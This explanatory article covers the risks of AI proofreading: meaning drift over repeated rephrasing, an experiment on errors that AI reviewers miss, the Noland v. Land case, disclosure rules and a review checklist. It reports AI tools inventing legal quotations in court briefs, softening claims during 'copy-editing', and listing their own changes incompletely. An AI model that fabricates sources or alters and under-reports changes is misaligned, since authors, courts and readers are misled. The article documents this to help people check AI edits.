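Small details seem to disappear before the general sense does. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times in a row. Software that predicted hospital readmissions from the rephrased notes did about as well as before, but software that assigned diagnosis codes got steadily worse. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar drift when models translate a text back and forth.

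Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a gradual change in meaning. Suppose an AI proofreader changes "may cause drowsiness" to "can cause drowsiness" in its first pass and to "causes drowsiness" in its second. Each edit might pass for a matter of style, but comparing the last version with the first shows that the text now presents a possibility as a fact.

### Errors that the software misses

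Comparing a text with its proofread version does not reveal mistakes the software overlooked. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how often this happens by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. His first set was so obvious that the systems caught nearly all of them, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated.

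These are errors of method and reporting, not spelling, so the test is closer to peer review than to proofreading. The table shows four of the 11 results Litvak lists. GPT-5.5 ran at its high reasoning setting. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review services.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 512 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
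| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Running the same model again found no additional errors, but different systems caught different errors, 93 in total. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

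Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, of which roughly seven matched planted errors. The rest may include real faults in the original papers as well as false alarms, and an author would have to read them all to tell which are which. Pooling the comments behind all 11 listed results would produce about 364 per paper, including duplicates. The catch rates are approximate because a language model matched comments to errors and Litvak only spot-checked the matches.

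LLM judges of clinical notes also struggle with omissions, but they have a transcript, whereas Litvak's systems had only the altered papers. He cites another benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models had both the original and a version with parts removed, and still did badly at identifying what was missing. An ordinary comparison program does this reliably, so an author should use one to look for lost sentences instead of asking the assistant whether it deleted anything, though neither will help with a point the author forgot to write.

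### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, a lawyer filed briefs that AI had "enhanced" but had not read the enhanced versions. Sylvia Noland, a Los Angeles leasing agent, had sued the owners of two properties for unpaid wages and commission. She lost without a trial and appealed.

Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the court that he wrote the first drafts himself, improved them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI tools to check for errors. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented, and the reply brief had many more. Most of the cases existed, which made the quotations look plausible. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated requests for summary judgment, but the decision never mentions summary judgment.

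Mostafavi also admitted relying on AI for citations to support his legal points, which goes well beyond proofreading. The opinion doesn't establish whether any of the false quotations were already in his drafts. If ChatGPT added them, a comparison with those drafts would have shown every one as new text. The other AI tools, which Mixon identifies in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* as Claude, Gemini and Grok, didn't keep the false quotations out of what he filed.

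The judges found the false quotations themselves. Mostafavi replied that he hadn't known AI could invent legal sources, called the errors isolated and asked to correct the briefs. The court refused, fined him $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and had another copy sent to the State Bar. Because nothing suggested that Noland knew about the false quotations, the judges considered her appeal on its merits, but she lost.

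The court did not make Mostafavi pay the other side's legal fees. A University of Wisconsin–Madison commentary (2025) points out that the opposing lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the false citations or documented their costs. Lawyers now have a financial reason to check their opponents' quotations as well as their own.

### Who answers for the edited text

Under *Noland*, the lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally read and verify every citation in it, whether the citation came from software, a trainee or another lawyer. The State Bar of California had already issued guidance in November 2023 telling lawyers to critically review, validate and correct what generative AI produces, so the California Court of Appeal didn't accept ignorance as an excuse. Other courts have gone further than a fine. A federal court in Alabama publicly reprimanded lawyers over invented citations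 and removed them from the case.

Academic journals generally hold the named authors responsible for the whole paper and don't accept AI systems as authors. They differ on whether authors must disclose AI editing. As of 2025, Springer Nature exempted AI-assisted copy-editing, meaning improvements to the grammar, style and readability of text that a person wrote. Elsevier exempted basic spelling and grammar checkers but asked authors to declare generative AI used in writing. Publishers revise these policies often, so authors should read the current one before submitting.

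An exemption for copy-editing is reasonable if the software only copy-edits. But GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of claims when asked to prepare a paper for review, which an author might still call copy-editing. Authors can also disclose more than a journal requires. Liao and colleagues state that they used AI assistants to edit their paper and checked the final text themselves.

Professional editors usually answer to the author or publisher who hired them. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, copy-editing norms call for small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice. An editor who presents an AI rewrite as a light edit has broken those norms even if every sentence is correct. ISO 17100, a 2015 standard for translation services, requires a second person to compare the translation with the original. Likewise, someone other than the software has to compare an AI-edited text with the original.

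### How to review an AI edit

No experiment described here tested a complete review procedure for AI proofreading. The evidence does favour these steps:

1. Save the original and ask the software to correct only definite errors. Don't ask it to strengthen the argument or anticipate criticism in the same pass.
2. Compare the result with the saved original in a separate program, and look only at tracked changes. The assistant's own list of changes may be incomplete.
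3. Accept or reject each change individually. If a text has 40 changes and each takes five seconds, this takes less than four minutes. If there are too many changes to review, reject the whole edit and ask for a lighter one, or give the software a few pages at a time.
4. Slow down at "not", "may", "all", "only" and similar words, and at technical terms.
5. Check every number and quotation against the original, including any in paragraphs that have moved. A quotation that wasn't in the original should come out unless the author can find it in the source.
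6. After several passes, compare the final version with the first original as well as with the previous version.
7. Read the finished text once from beginning to end for mistakes that the software left alone.

The original can be wrong too. If an author misquoted a case in her first draft and the software left the quotation untouched, a comparison of the two versions will show no change to it. She will find the mistake only by opening the case and reading the passage.
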